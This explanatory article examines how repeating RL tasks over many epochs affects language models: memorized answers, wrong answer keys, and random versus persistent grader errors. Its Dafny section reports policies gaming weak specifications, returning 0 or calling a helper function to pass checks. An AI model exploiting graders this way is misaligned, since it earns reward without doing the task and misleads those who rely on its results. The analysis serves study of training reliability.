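# Repeated epochs over a fixed pool of reinforcement learning tasks: memorized answers and grader quirks

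## Task pools, epochs and graders

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a common way of training language models on mathematics, code and office work, an automatic check produces the score.

The policy is the model being trained, and a rollout is one attempt by the policy at one task. The grader, or verifier, is the program or model that turns a rollout into a reward. It may compare the final answer with a reference answer, run a test suite, or prompt a second model for a judgement. The task pool is the set of tasks a run can draw on, each with its grader, and an epoch is one full pass through the pool.

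Task pools are finite, so a long training run repeats tasks, and the same grader scores each attempt. Some of what the policy learns is skill that carries over to held-out tasks, which are never used for training. Some of it may help only within the pool, such as the answer to one problem, a gap in one test suite, or a quirk of the checker that scores every task. The opportunity for this kind of learning depends partly on how often the run repeats each task.

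### One training step

Most of the runs below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that judges each rollout against other rollouts on the same task. In one step the training program draws B tasks from the pool. For each task the policy writes G rollouts, sampling at random so that they differ, and the grader scores them. Each rollout then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

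A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1 … r_G)) / std(r_1 … r_G)

The update raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain from a large change to the policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, reports B = 32 tasks per update and G = 16 rollouts per task.

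With pass/fail rewards the formula becomes simple. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives that a passing rollout's advantage is the square root of (failures ÷ passes) in its group. Take a group of 16:

- If one rollout passes, it gets about +3.9 and the fifteen failures get about −0.26 each.
- If eight pass, the passes get +1 and the failures −1.
- If fifteen pass, each gets about +0.26 and the lone failure gets −3.9.

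So the weight of a success depends on how rare it was in its group, but the total push from the group is largest when successes and failures are evenly split. The positive advantages then add up to 8, compared with 3.9 in the first and last cases. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for the gradient, using a simplified version of the objective without clipping.

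*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, because the division inflates the advantages on tasks that are nearly always or nearly never solved. Without it, a lone success in a group of 16 has an advantage of 0.94, compared with 0.5 for each success in an even split. Rare successes still get a larger advantage, but the difference is much smaller than with the division.

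This calculation uses only the reward, so a wrong response that the grader passes gets the same advantage that a correct one would have got in its place.

### When the whole group gets the same score

If all 16 rollouts pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the task uses compute but the policy learns nothing from it. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that GRPO automatically concentrates on tasks at the edge of what the policy can do.

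Such groups are common. In *Selective Rollout* (2026), which trained on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores, about 40% of the rollouts in the gradient batch had zero advantage. Because the loss is an average over all rollouts, these zeros shrink the step that the other groups would have produced. Cutting their share to about 28% made the gradient 1.16 times as large. The Olmo team deletes these groups and samples more tasks to keep the batch full.

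Over repeated epochs, the policy therefore doesn't learn from every visit to a task. A task that it always solves produces no gradient, however many times it is repeated. A task that it nearly always fails can still produce one, because each epoch brings G new attempts and one success is enough. Suppose the policy solves a task 2% of the time. All attempts in a group of 16 then fail on 72% of visits. Over ten visits, the chance of at least one success is 96% if the policy doesn't change in between.

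A judge model that returns a score anywhere between 0 and 1, as the Olmo team uses for chat, should produce exact ties much less often than a pass/fail grader. Tasks scored this way probably keep producing updates long after a pass/fail task would have stopped, and some of those updates will rest on meaningless differences in score.

### The arithmetic of repetition

Write S for the number of training steps and N for the number of tasks in the pool. The run makes

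E = S·B / N

epochs, and each task receives E·G rollouts on average. The total number of rollouts, S·B·G, does not contain N at all. At a fixed compute budget, then, pool size sets the amount of repetition.

A run of 1,000 steps with 32 tasks per step and 16 rollouts per task produces 512,000 rollouts. With a pool of 1,000 tasks, the run makes 32 epochs and every task gets 512 rollouts. The policy returns to a given task about every 31 steps, and training on other tasks changes it in between. With a pool of 100,000 tasks, the same run covers only 0.32 of an epoch. The average is 5.1 rollouts per task, but 32,000 tasks get 16 each and the other 68,000 get none.

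(This supposes that the program shuffles the pool and works through it. If it draws each task at random from the whole pool instead, one nominal epoch misses about 37% of the tasks and hits others two or three times.)

In the large pool, the policy never returns to a task, so what it learns there can earn reward later only if it helps on other tasks. In the small pool, a trick that works on a single task has 32 chances to earn reward. But if one grader scores every task, it scores 512,000 rollouts in each run, so a bigger pool reduces the policy's exposure to each task without reducing its exposure to the shared grader.

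### Epochs over the pool and reuse of a batch

"Epoch" has a second meaning in this literature, and *DeepSeek-R1* uses both within a few lines. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that used only reinforcement learning, for 10,400 steps, or "1.6 training epochs", meaning passes through the questions. It trained on each batch of outputs for "a single inner epoch", meaning one pass over the same rollouts. DeepSeek generated 8,192 outputs at a time (16 for each of 512 questions), split them at random into 16 mini-batches, took one step on each, and then discarded them.

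A further inner epoch would have repeated the update on the same 8,192 texts, with no new attempts or grading. In a further epoch over the pool, the updated policy writes new answers to the same questions, and the grader scores them. This difference matters when the grader makes mistakes. Reusing a batch only trains the policy further on a lucky rollout it has already produced, whereas returning to the task tests whether the updated policy produces the same lucky response again. If it does, and the grader makes the same mistake every time it scores that response, the policy is rewarded again.

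Splitting a batch is different from both of these. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes steps of 256 tasks split into four mini-batches of 64, so each step makes four updates but uses each rollout only once. *Right Makes Might* (2026) explains that GPU memory limits are the reason for using even smaller micro-batches. The program processes them one at a time and adds up their gradients before it changes any weights.

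Supervised fine-tuning is closer to reusing a batch, because the model imitates the same target texts in every epoch. The Olmo team stopped supervised fine-tuning after two epochs to avoid overfitting. That limit does not carry over directly to RLVR, where the policy writes a new text each time it sees a task.

### How far real runs repeat

In *AGENTMERCURY* (Jeong and Yoon, 2026), a model evidently gained transferable skill without completing an epoch. AgentMercury generates simulated companies, complete with customer databases, email and chat, and sets tasks inside them. Its training corpus holds 43,300 tasks in 4,326 companies. Jeong and Yoon trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, for 200 steps with 16 tasks per step and 8 rollouts per task. The run used 3,200 tasks, 7.4% of the corpus, and repeated none of them in a later step. The model still improved on two tests that were not used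 in training, from 12.3 to 15.7 on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of office workflows, and from 45.9 to 56.0 on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition.

Despite the 7.4% figure, the policy may have seen near-repeats, because the corpus is built from shared templates. By a word-frequency measure, 8.3% of its tasks have a near-identical twin (similarity above 0.99), mostly in a different company. The programmatic checks on the final database take only three forms: a record exists, a field equals a value, or a field does not equal a value. A flaw in that shared checking code could earn the policy reward on thousands of tasks within the first tenth of an epoch.

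Several other published runs stop at one or two epochs. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and stopped after one epoch for lack of compute. *VerIF* (2025) trained models to follow instructions for at most one epoch, ending early if a validation score stalled. Its best checkpoints usually came within 200 steps, after at most 6,400 prompts. *Right Makes Might* made two epochs over a public set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) ran much longer, training on sets of 128 examples for at least 1,000 epochs, and for up to 2,000 if performance was still rising. In the table, the last column is the product of the two before it, except in the first row.

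| Run | Task pool | Epochs | Rollouts per visit | Rollouts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and Yoon | 43,300 simulated office tasks | 0.074 | 8 | 8 for 3,200 tasks, none for the rest |
| *Rewarding the Unlikely* | theorems in Lean | 1 | 32 | 32 |
| *VerIF* | instruction-following prompts | at most 1 | 16 | at most 16 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero) | mathematics, code and logic questions | 1.6 | 16 | about 26 |
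| *Right Makes Might* | about 17,000 mathematics problems | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* | 128 satellite-image examples | at least 1,000 | 4 | at least 4,000 |

The number of epochs can easily vary between two and a thousand because public pools differ so much in size. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) uses two of them, DSR-Uniform with 10,000 problems and ORZ with 57,000. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* uses a schedule of 1,000 steps with 256 tasks each. That schedule would give about 26 epochs over DSR-Uniform, 4.5 over ORZ and 2.4 over the pool for the reasoning version of Olmo 3. Training on a single example, which the next section covers, is the extreme case, with a pool of one task.

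The Olmo team breaks its pools down by source, and the breakdown shows how unevenly graders spread over tasks. The reasoning model's pool has 104,869 prompts and the pool for the plain instruction-following model has 171,950. In the first of these:

- 30,186 mathematics problems share one rule-based checker, which normalizes the answer and compares it with a reference.
- 30,186 instruction-following prompts go through a common set of functions that test constraints.
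- 21,387 chat prompts go to a judge model.
- 23,110 coding problems share the machinery that runs the tests, but each has a test suite of its own.

A flaw in the mathematics checker might be exploited on 30,186 problems, while a flaw in one coding problem's test suite can be exploited only on that problem.

### What tasks cost, and who reuses them

Companies that train the strongest models buy many of their tasks or build them in-house. Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, gathered input from 18 people at environment vendors, frontier laboratories and newer model developers. Several said one task costs $200 to $2,000, with $20,000 possible but rare. At $200 to $2,000 per task, a pool the size of the Olmo reasoning pool would cost between $21 million and $210 million. The price and scarcity of tasks are both reasons to use them more than once. Interviewees said the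 main bottleneck was maintaining quality while scaling, and they named robustness against reward hacking (collecting reward without doing the task) as the most important mark of quality.

Multiple interviewees also wanted tasks to have a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. This is consistent with the fact that a group gives no learning signal when all its rollouts fail. A developer might also drop a task once the policy passes it about 70% of the time. Such a rule would limit the number of epochs an easy task receives, but the interviews don't show how widely developers follow it.

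Barber and Denain also repeat an estimate that each task uses about $2,400 of compute over its life. The figure comes from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), which multiplies 500,000 tokens per rollout by $15 per million tokens and by a group of 64 to get $480 per task per run, then assumes five reuses. Two of these inputs are questionable. The 500,000 is extrapolated from transcripts of about 100,000 tokens, and the paper attributes the group of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, whose own report gives 16. With 16, the lifetime figure drops to $600. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu's company, Mechanize, sells such tasks, and they were arguing that laboratories should pay more for them.

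The five reuses are spread "across research and production runs", so they are not five epochs of one run. A run that starts from a fresh checkpoint carries over no learning about the task from earlier runs, so this reuse spreads the purchase price without adding rollouts to a single policy. Non-exclusive sales, at roughly a quarter to a fifth of the exclusive price, have the same effect because they put the same task into several companies' pools.

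The table has no number for the closed frontier models, and any value of E for them would be a guess. Barber and Denain give no pool size or epoch count for any laboratory. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) had to assume that future runs would resemble DeepSeek-R1 in epochs and group size, and acknowledged that they did not have "much data" on the question.

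## Memorized answers and memorized tasks

A policy has memorized a training task if training raises its reward on that task but not on changed versions of it or on held-out tasks. For example, a policy trained on a problem that asks for the area of a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15 may learn to write 84 whenever that text appears. If the sides change to 5, 5 and 6 and the policy can't find the new area, 12, its reward came from a stored answer. If it can, training taught it a usable skill, even if this was the only triangle problem in the pool.

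The model may also have memorized the answer during pretraining, because the problem and its solution appeared in the pretraining text. It would then pass the original problem and fail the changed one, just like a model that memorized the answer during reinforcement learning. Measuring the pass rate before the first reinforcement learning update distinguishes the two cases.

Held-out tasks are a more common test than altered tasks, because altering a task requires working out a new answer and sometimes a new grader. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives high-probability lower bounds on a trained model's accuracy on unseen data. For the small model Qwen3.5-4B, the bounds exceed the base model's accuracy by 9–51%, so some of the gain must have carried over to unseen data. The bounds apply only when the unseen data come from the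 same distribution as the training set. If the same faulty grader scores both sets, the bounds would presumably also count wrong answers that it accepts as correct.

### Game agents and their levels

Researchers studied this problem in game-playing agents before it came up in language models. The common benchmarks used the same game levels for training and testing, so an agent that had memorized those levels scored as well as one that could also play new ones.

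Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game that could separate the two. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the right, past obstacles that kill it on contact. The game generates each level from a seed number, so the supply is practically unlimited. The researchers trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on a stream of new ones, each for 256 million timesteps, and repeated the experiment five times with fresh sets. They compared each agent's score on its own levels with its score on unseen ones.

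Agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 levels and still noticeably with 16,000. The agent with an unlimited supply did best, playing about 2 million levels once each. If the other agents played a similar number of episodes, the agent with 100 levels played each one about 20,000 times, the agent with 4,000 levels about 500 times, and the agent with 16,000 levels about 125 times. Likewise, for a given amount of training, a language model repeats each task more often when its task pool is smaller.

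In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), policies trained on one level of a Zelda game scored close to the maximum on that level but often scored below a random policy on others. Training on four levels improved scores on unseen levels only slightly. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2018) found that agents in simulated continuous tasks generalized well once the training data were diverse enough.

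More varied behaviour also helps in some settings. With 500 CoinRun levels, Cobbe and colleagues narrowed the gap using standard remedies from supervised learning, such as weight penalties and altered images. Randomness helped more than any of these, whether they overrode some of the agent's actions or increased the entropy bonus, a term in the objective that rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. But they also cite a study of maze-running agents by a different Zhang and colleagues, in which random starts and "sticky actions" often failed to prevent memorization. Sticky actions sometimes repeat the agent's last move, which should disrupt a memorized sequence.

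These agents started with almost no knowledge, so their abilities came from the levels they trained on. A language model already knows a great deal before this training, so training on a tiny pool of tasks affects it differently.

### One training problem

Training on a single task can improve performance on other tasks, although the CoinRun evidence suggests it should produce only memorization. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics, on one problem. Its accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on the 1,209 problems from which they had picked that one gave 73.6% and 35.9%. They report the checkpoints that did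 best on the benchmarks themselves, which probably inflates all of these numbers a little.

To choose the problem, they first trained the model on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps, then ranked the problems by how much the model's accuracy on each one varied across epochs. Two of the best were a question about wind pressure on a sail, ranked first, and a geometry question, ranked thirteenth. The choice mattered little, since nearly every problem they tried gave a gain of about 30 points on MATH500. The exceptions were two problems whose reference answer the policy almost never produced. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the chosen problem and sampled eight rollouts per copy, so every step used 1,024 rollouts of the same problem.

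The gain extended beyond geometry. After training on the geometry question, the model's accuracy on the algebra part of MATH500 rose from 37.1% to 89.5%, and on number theory from 24.2% to 83.9%. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rose from 48.0% to 55.8%. Training on the full 1,209 problems instead lowered the ARC-Easy score to 42.2%.

Training accuracy reached nearly 100% before step 100 in both runs, and test accuracy kept rising afterwards. Wang and colleagues call this *post-saturation generalization*. The six-benchmark average rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 for the wind problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 for the geometry problem. They didn't see this with the 1,209-problem pool, where test scores stopped improving after about step 1,000 and training accuracy still hadn't saturated at step 2,000.

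The size of this late gain needs some context. These are the MATH500 results for the wind problem, along with the share of responses that put a final answer in the box the grader looks for:

| Step | Responses with a boxed answer | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8% |
| 500 | 96.6% | 70.4% |
| 1,300 | 96.6% | 72.2% |
| 1,860 | 94.2% | 74.0% |

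Of the 38 points gained, 34 arrived in the first 60 steps. Post-saturation generalization accounts for about four on this benchmark.

The policy eventually overfit, after about 1,400 steps on the wind problem and 1,800 on the geometry problem. By then it had produced more than 1.4 million rollouts of the same question. At step 1,860, its responses to the training problem mixed the correct calculation into long stretches of meaningless multilingual text, but its answers to test problems remained readable and its MATH500 accuracy was 74%.

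### Why one problem was enough

Wang and colleagues argue that the ability was already in the base model and training drew it out. They point out that a single example adds almost no knowledge, and that the base model could already nearly solve the wind problem. It was likely to get every step right except the last, a cube root.

Their controls support this and suggest that much of the gain came from something simpler than better reasoning. When they rewarded the model for any answer the grader could parse, right or wrong, MATH500 accuracy still reached 65.4%. Rewarding only the reference answer to the wind problem raised accuracy another 7.4 points. Entropy loss alone, the language-model counterpart of the entropy bonus in CoinRun, brought the model to 63.4% in 20 steps with no reward.

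The base model evidently failed in ways that had little to do with mathematics. About 40% of its MATH500 responses ended in repetition, which may have kept it from giving a final answer, compared with about 20% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 2% for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training on the wind problem raised the three models' scores by 36.8, 28.2 and 5.0 points, respectively. The models differ in many other ways, but training on one problem seems to help most when the base model has a fixable fault such as this repetition.

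The policy was doing more than moving its old answers into boxes, however. Wang and colleagues had a second model judge whether each response contained the right answer anywhere, boxed or not, and the share of correct responses rose from 35.8% to 74.6%. They also put the wind problem, with a solution written by the model, into the prompt as an example. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training, close to the 79.2% it reached through reinforcement learning.

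The base model may still have seen some MATH500 problems in pretraining, in which case some of what training drew out was recall. AIME 2025, another of the six benchmarks, is a cleaner test because the competition took place after the release of Qwen2.5-Math. Training on the wind problem raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 4.6% to 7.1%. The competition has 30 questions, so this gain is less than one question, which is too little to settle the matter.

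Learning continued when nearly every rollout passed, even though a group in which all rollouts pass gives no gradient. Wang and colleagues say that entropy loss keeps the policy varied enough to fail occasionally. At 99.5% accuracy, about five of the 1,024 rollouts in a step would fail. In a group of eight with one failure, the failure gets an advantage of −2.65 and each success gets +0.38, so rare failures strongly affect the update. They measured the policy gradient and found that it stayed above zero after step 100. Without entropy loss, the model improved little beyond step 150. They hypothesize that the problem then acts as a check on exploration, because the update penalizes any new way of writing that breaks an answer the policy already gets right, but they leave the proof to later work.

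Rising test accuracy after training accuracy has saturated resembles *grokking*, in which a network first fits its training data while doing badly on test data, and then, after much more training, suddenly generalizes. Grokking depends heavily on regularization such as weight decay, so Wang and colleagues removed the parts of their loss one at a time:

- With only the policy gradient term, MATH500 accuracy reached 71.8%.
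- Adding weight decay gave 71.4%, and adding a penalty for drifting from the original model gave 70.8%.
- Adding entropy loss to all of these gave 74.8%.
- Weight decay and the drift penalty without the policy gradient gave 39.0%, barely above the base model.

This is good evidence that weight decay isn't the cause. The curve also has a different shape from grokking, in which test performance stays poor long after the network has fitted its training data. Here, most of the test gain came before or alongside the training gain.

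### A verifier run that overfitted

In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a larger pool and saw something closer to ordinary overfitting. The pool held 618 programming problems, with 265 others held out for validation. Each problem came with a formal specification in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks mathematically that a program meets its specification. Each training step used 16 problems, with eight rollouts per problem. A program that verified earned 1, one that only compiled earned 0.1, and anything else earned 0. An added check gave 0 to programs that altered the specification or switched off verification.

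Validation reward started at 0.022 and peaked at 0.581 at step 430, during the twelfth epoch. Training reward was then about the same, at 0.595. By step 500, training reward had risen to 0.752 and validation reward had fallen to 0.539. The run ended after 13.3 epochs and an estimated 199,662 verifier calls, about three times the number of training rollouts, probably because the grader runs Dafny more than once per program and also scores the validation set.

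Tan interprets the late divergence as overfitting. The direction of the change is consistent with that, but the fall in validation reward is weak evidence by itself. It amounts to about 11 of 265 problems, with one attempt at each, and sampling error alone is about 0.03. The peak is also the best of roughly a hundred evaluations, so chance probably raised it somewhat. The gap of 0.21 between training and validation reward is stronger evidence, although the training figure appears to come from a single batch of 16 problems.

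By then the policy had learned some Dafny, but it had also learned to exploit weak specifications. Tan inspected five validation problems at each checkpoint and found that many rewarded programs were trivial. One specification required only that the result be non-negative, so the policy returned 0. Another included a helper function that computed the required answer, so the policy called the helper. The policy had never trained on these problems, so it can't have memorized their answers. Its way of exploiting weak specifications carried over to new problems, and an unknown part of the rise from 0.022 to 0.581 came from these exploits. Held-out reward can detect memorization in a run like this, but it doesn't distinguish skill from an exploit that works on the held-out tasks.

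Tan then used a language model to filter out problems with trivial, leaky or unfaithful specifications, and trained again on 919 problems from a wider range of sources. Held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150, a little over seven epochs in. Training reward also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090. Memorization would have kept training reward high, so something else went wrong in this run. The small number of epochs is another reason not to attribute every late decline to overfitting to the pool.

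### Why the two runs differ

The amount of repetition can't explain the difference. The Dafny policy showed a gap with about 105 rollouts per problem, while Wang and colleagues' policy produced over a million rollouts of one problem and its test scores held up. Test scores in their 1,209-problem run kept improving until step 1,000, in about the 106th epoch, while the Dafny run lasted 13 epochs.

Part of the difference is that Tan uses "overfitting" to mean that training reward diverged from validation reward, while Wang and colleagues use it to mean that the model's text on the training problem broke down. Wang and colleagues' run had a gap of about 30 points by Tan's measure from step 100 onwards, with nearly 100% on the training problem and about 70% on MATH500. That gap is weak evidence of overfitting, because the training problem was easier than the test problems. The trend in held-out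 scores is a better guide, and it was upward in the one-problem runs.

What the model can do before training probably matters most. Qwen2.5-Math could already do much of the mathematics, so training only had to make it use what it knew, and one problem can be enough for that. Tan's model earned almost no reward on Dafny at the start and had to learn the skill from 618 problems, as the game agents had to learn from their levels. A policy that starts without the skill has more to gain from learning the specifics of its training problems.

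The quality of the reward is another possible explanation. Earning the reward on the wind problem takes a calculation of several steps. When Wang and colleagues reduced the problem to its last step, the cube root of 2,048, the model reached only 65.4% on MATH500, the same as with the format reward. Many Dafny specifications required even less, and Tan found that rewarded programs quickly became short and repetitive.

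The third is exploration. Wang and colleagues' late gains depended on entropy loss, and the Dafny settings Tan lists include none. Tan also trained without a penalty for drifting from the original model, but Wang and colleagues' ablation suggests the penalty made little difference, at least in their setting. The two runs differ in all these respects at once, so the ranking here is a judgement.

### When the answer key is wrong

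The wind problem's reference answer is 12.8, but it should be 12.7, because the cube root of 2,048 is 12.699. In 128 attempts, the base model wrote 12.7 (or 12.70) 57.8% of the time and 12.8 only 6.3% of the time. After fewer than 100 steps of training, it had learned to give the rewarded answer, 12.8, almost every time instead of the more accurate 12.7.

A wrong key is a persistent error, meaning the grader makes the same mistake whenever the same response appears. At the start, about 41% of groups of eight would contain at least one 12.8, the wrong answer. In a group with exactly one, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, including any that wrote the correct answer, 12.7. Each return to the problem rewards the wrong answer again. Once the policy nearly always writes 12.8, a lone 12.7 in a group gets −2.65. In an ordinary pool, more epochs therefore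 first make the wrong answer more common and then penalize departures from it.

In this instance the false answer did little harm to the general skill, presumably because the reasoning that leads to 12.8 is nearly the same as the reasoning that leads to 12.7. Wang and colleagues then varied the key to see when harm would appear:

| Reference answer for the wind problem | Did training accuracy converge? | MATH500 accuracy |
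|---|---|---|
| 12.8 (original) | yes | 74.8% |
| 12.7 (correct) | yes | 73.4% |
| 4 (wrong, but a guess the base model sometimes makes) | yes | 57.0% |
| a large arbitrary number | no | 64.4% |
| none (entropy loss only) | no | 63.4% |

Training went worst when the answer key was a wrong answer that the policy could find. With an impossible key, no rollout earned reward, so only the entropy loss affected training, and the result was about the same as with no key. When the key was 4, a wrong answer, the policy found it, was rewarded for it, and learned whatever reasoning led to it. Its final MATH500 accuracy was about 16 points below that of the policy trained with the correct key, though still well above the base model's 36.0%.

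In the same work, Wang and colleagues put random wrong answers on 60% of the 1,209 problems, and MATH500 accuracy fell only from 73.6% to 71.8%. At 90% it fell to 67.8%, below what they got from the wind problem alone. They made the wrong answers by adding or subtracting small numbers and sometimes changing the sign. The policy probably wrote many of these answers rarely or never, and a problem with such an answer gives little or no reward and mostly wastes compute. Real answer keys may contain more harmful wrong answers, such as the result of a common slip that a policy will also make from time to time.

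A much larger model provides a clear case of a stored false answer. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes "answer thrashing", in which the model switches back and forth between two answers during training. In the published transcript, the model repeatedly calculates the area of a triangle as 24, which is correct, but keeps writing 48 and gives 48 as its final answer. Training had mistakenly given higher reward for 48. Anthropic often saw this behaviour on problems with incorrect labels. It doesn't report how many times training had repeated the triangle problem.

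Anthropic also traced the answer 48 to an internal feature that promotes writing "48" and was already active while the model was reading the problem statement. A second tool, which puts a model's internal states into words, described the same text as a familiar geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. So the stored answer was tied to recognizing the problem and was in place before any calculation began, though the model could still do the calculation. Anthropic saw no distress of this kind in ordinary pilot use of the model, where a user would be unlikely to pose that exact problem.

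## Grader errors that belong to one task and errors that many tasks share

The grader for the mislabelled triangle problem rewarded 48 whenever the policy gave that answer, but the error affected only that problem. Some other grader errors are random, so the same response passes on one visit and fails on the next. Others affect many tasks, so the same wrong response earns reward on each of them.

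These differences matter most for accepted errors, the wrong responses that a grader rewards. Graders also reject correct responses, which is the more common error for checkers that compare a mathematical answer with a reference. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Rejecting correct responses slows learning and can teach a policy odd habits, such as answering in Chinese to get past a checker that rejects English, but it doesn't reward wrong answers.

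### Random errors and Youden's J

Suppose a grader passes 90% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones, and makes a fresh draw each time. The difference between the two rates is Youden's J:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate = 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70

Over ten visits to a task, a repeated correct response earns reward about nine times and a repeated wrong response about twice. The wrong response sometimes outscores the correct one, but this becomes less likely over more epochs because each visit brings a new draw of the grader's error. GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the 0.20 expected reward common to all responses. The grader's errors shrink the expected reward gap between a correct and a wrong response from 1 to 0.70.

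Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole run. If p is the probability that the policy gets a problem wrong, then in their simplified model of GRPO

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The other factors are all positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. With J above zero the wrong responses die out, and with J below zero they take over. The size of J affects the speed: at J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps.

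To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for two epochs and flipped the grader's verdicts at random, with five runs per setting. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | Wrong responses that passed | Correct responses that failed | Validation problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
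| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction matches the prediction in every row. The model also predicts that noisy runs eventually catch up with clean ones, but two epochs are too few to show that. The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that accepted errors do more damage than wrongful rejections, though the gap is only 1.4 points.

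Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested a different kind of random error, which affects a whole group of rollouts at once. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python exercises from the MBPP dataset and, with some probability, inverted the test results for every rollout in a group. This flips the sign of each advantage in the group. If a fraction f of groups is inverted, the average advantage is (1 − 2f) times the clean one, so inverting 20% of groups leaves it with the same sign and 60% of its size.

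Average reward on 90 held-out exercises stayed within one point of the clean run's 0.890 at every tested rate up to 20%. It was about two points lower at 30% and dropped substantially at 40% and above. These estimates are imprecise, and at 20% the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse than the clean run to 1.8 points better.

Errors that hit single rollouts seem to hurt more than errors that hit a whole group, because they scramble the ranking inside the group. At a 10% error rate, the best reward was 0.864 when flipping individual rollouts, 0.891 when flipping whole groups, and 0.900 with clean training. The 0.864 figure comes from only two runs.

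Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise each time the run returned to an exercise, and their result depends on this. If each grade has a 20% chance of being inverted, an exercise visited ten times has about a 3% chance of getting at least five inverted grades. If the same exercises got inverted grades every time, a fifth of the pool would train the model toward wrong answers on all ten visits. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments don't model persistent blind spots in a grader, and that they haven't established robustness to persistent biases.

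### When the error comes back every time

Suppose the grader with J = 0.70 makes persistent errors when it accepts wrong responses. It still passes 20% of wrong responses at the start of training, but it always passes one particular fifth of them and never passes the rest. An audit of the starting policy would find the same error rates and the same J. But correct responses still fail 10% of the time, while the accepted wrong ones never fail, so a wrong response has the highest expected reward.

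As the policy moves towards wrong responses that the grader accepts, the false-positive rate climbs towards 1 and J falls towards 0.90 − 1 = −0.10, the value at which Rad and colleagues' model collapsed. With persistent errors, J depends on the policy as well as the grader. If the grader never failed a correct response, correct responses and accepted wrong ones would earn the same reward, so the reward would not push the policy away from whichever it reached first. In both cases, the policy must first produce an accepted wrong response.

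Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the effect of persistent errors by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three epochs on problems with wrong answer keys. The wrong keys were the model's own mistaken answers, so the policy could easily find them. Earlier work on the same data reported little harm, but Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. With those removed, accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

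A loss of 1.5 points at 10% is not clearly worse than what random errors cost at the same rate, although the models and tasks differ. The difference shows up when researchers try to correct for the error. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, assume random errors with known rates and replace the reward r with

(r − false-positive rate) / J

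In the running example, a pass becomes 0.8 / 0.7 = 1.14 and a fail becomes −0.2 / 0.7 = −0.29, so correct responses average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0. But the formula gives every pass the same corrected value, whichever problem it came from. On a problem with a wrong answer key, every pass is an error and every correct answer fails, so J is negative there even if it is well above zero over the pool.

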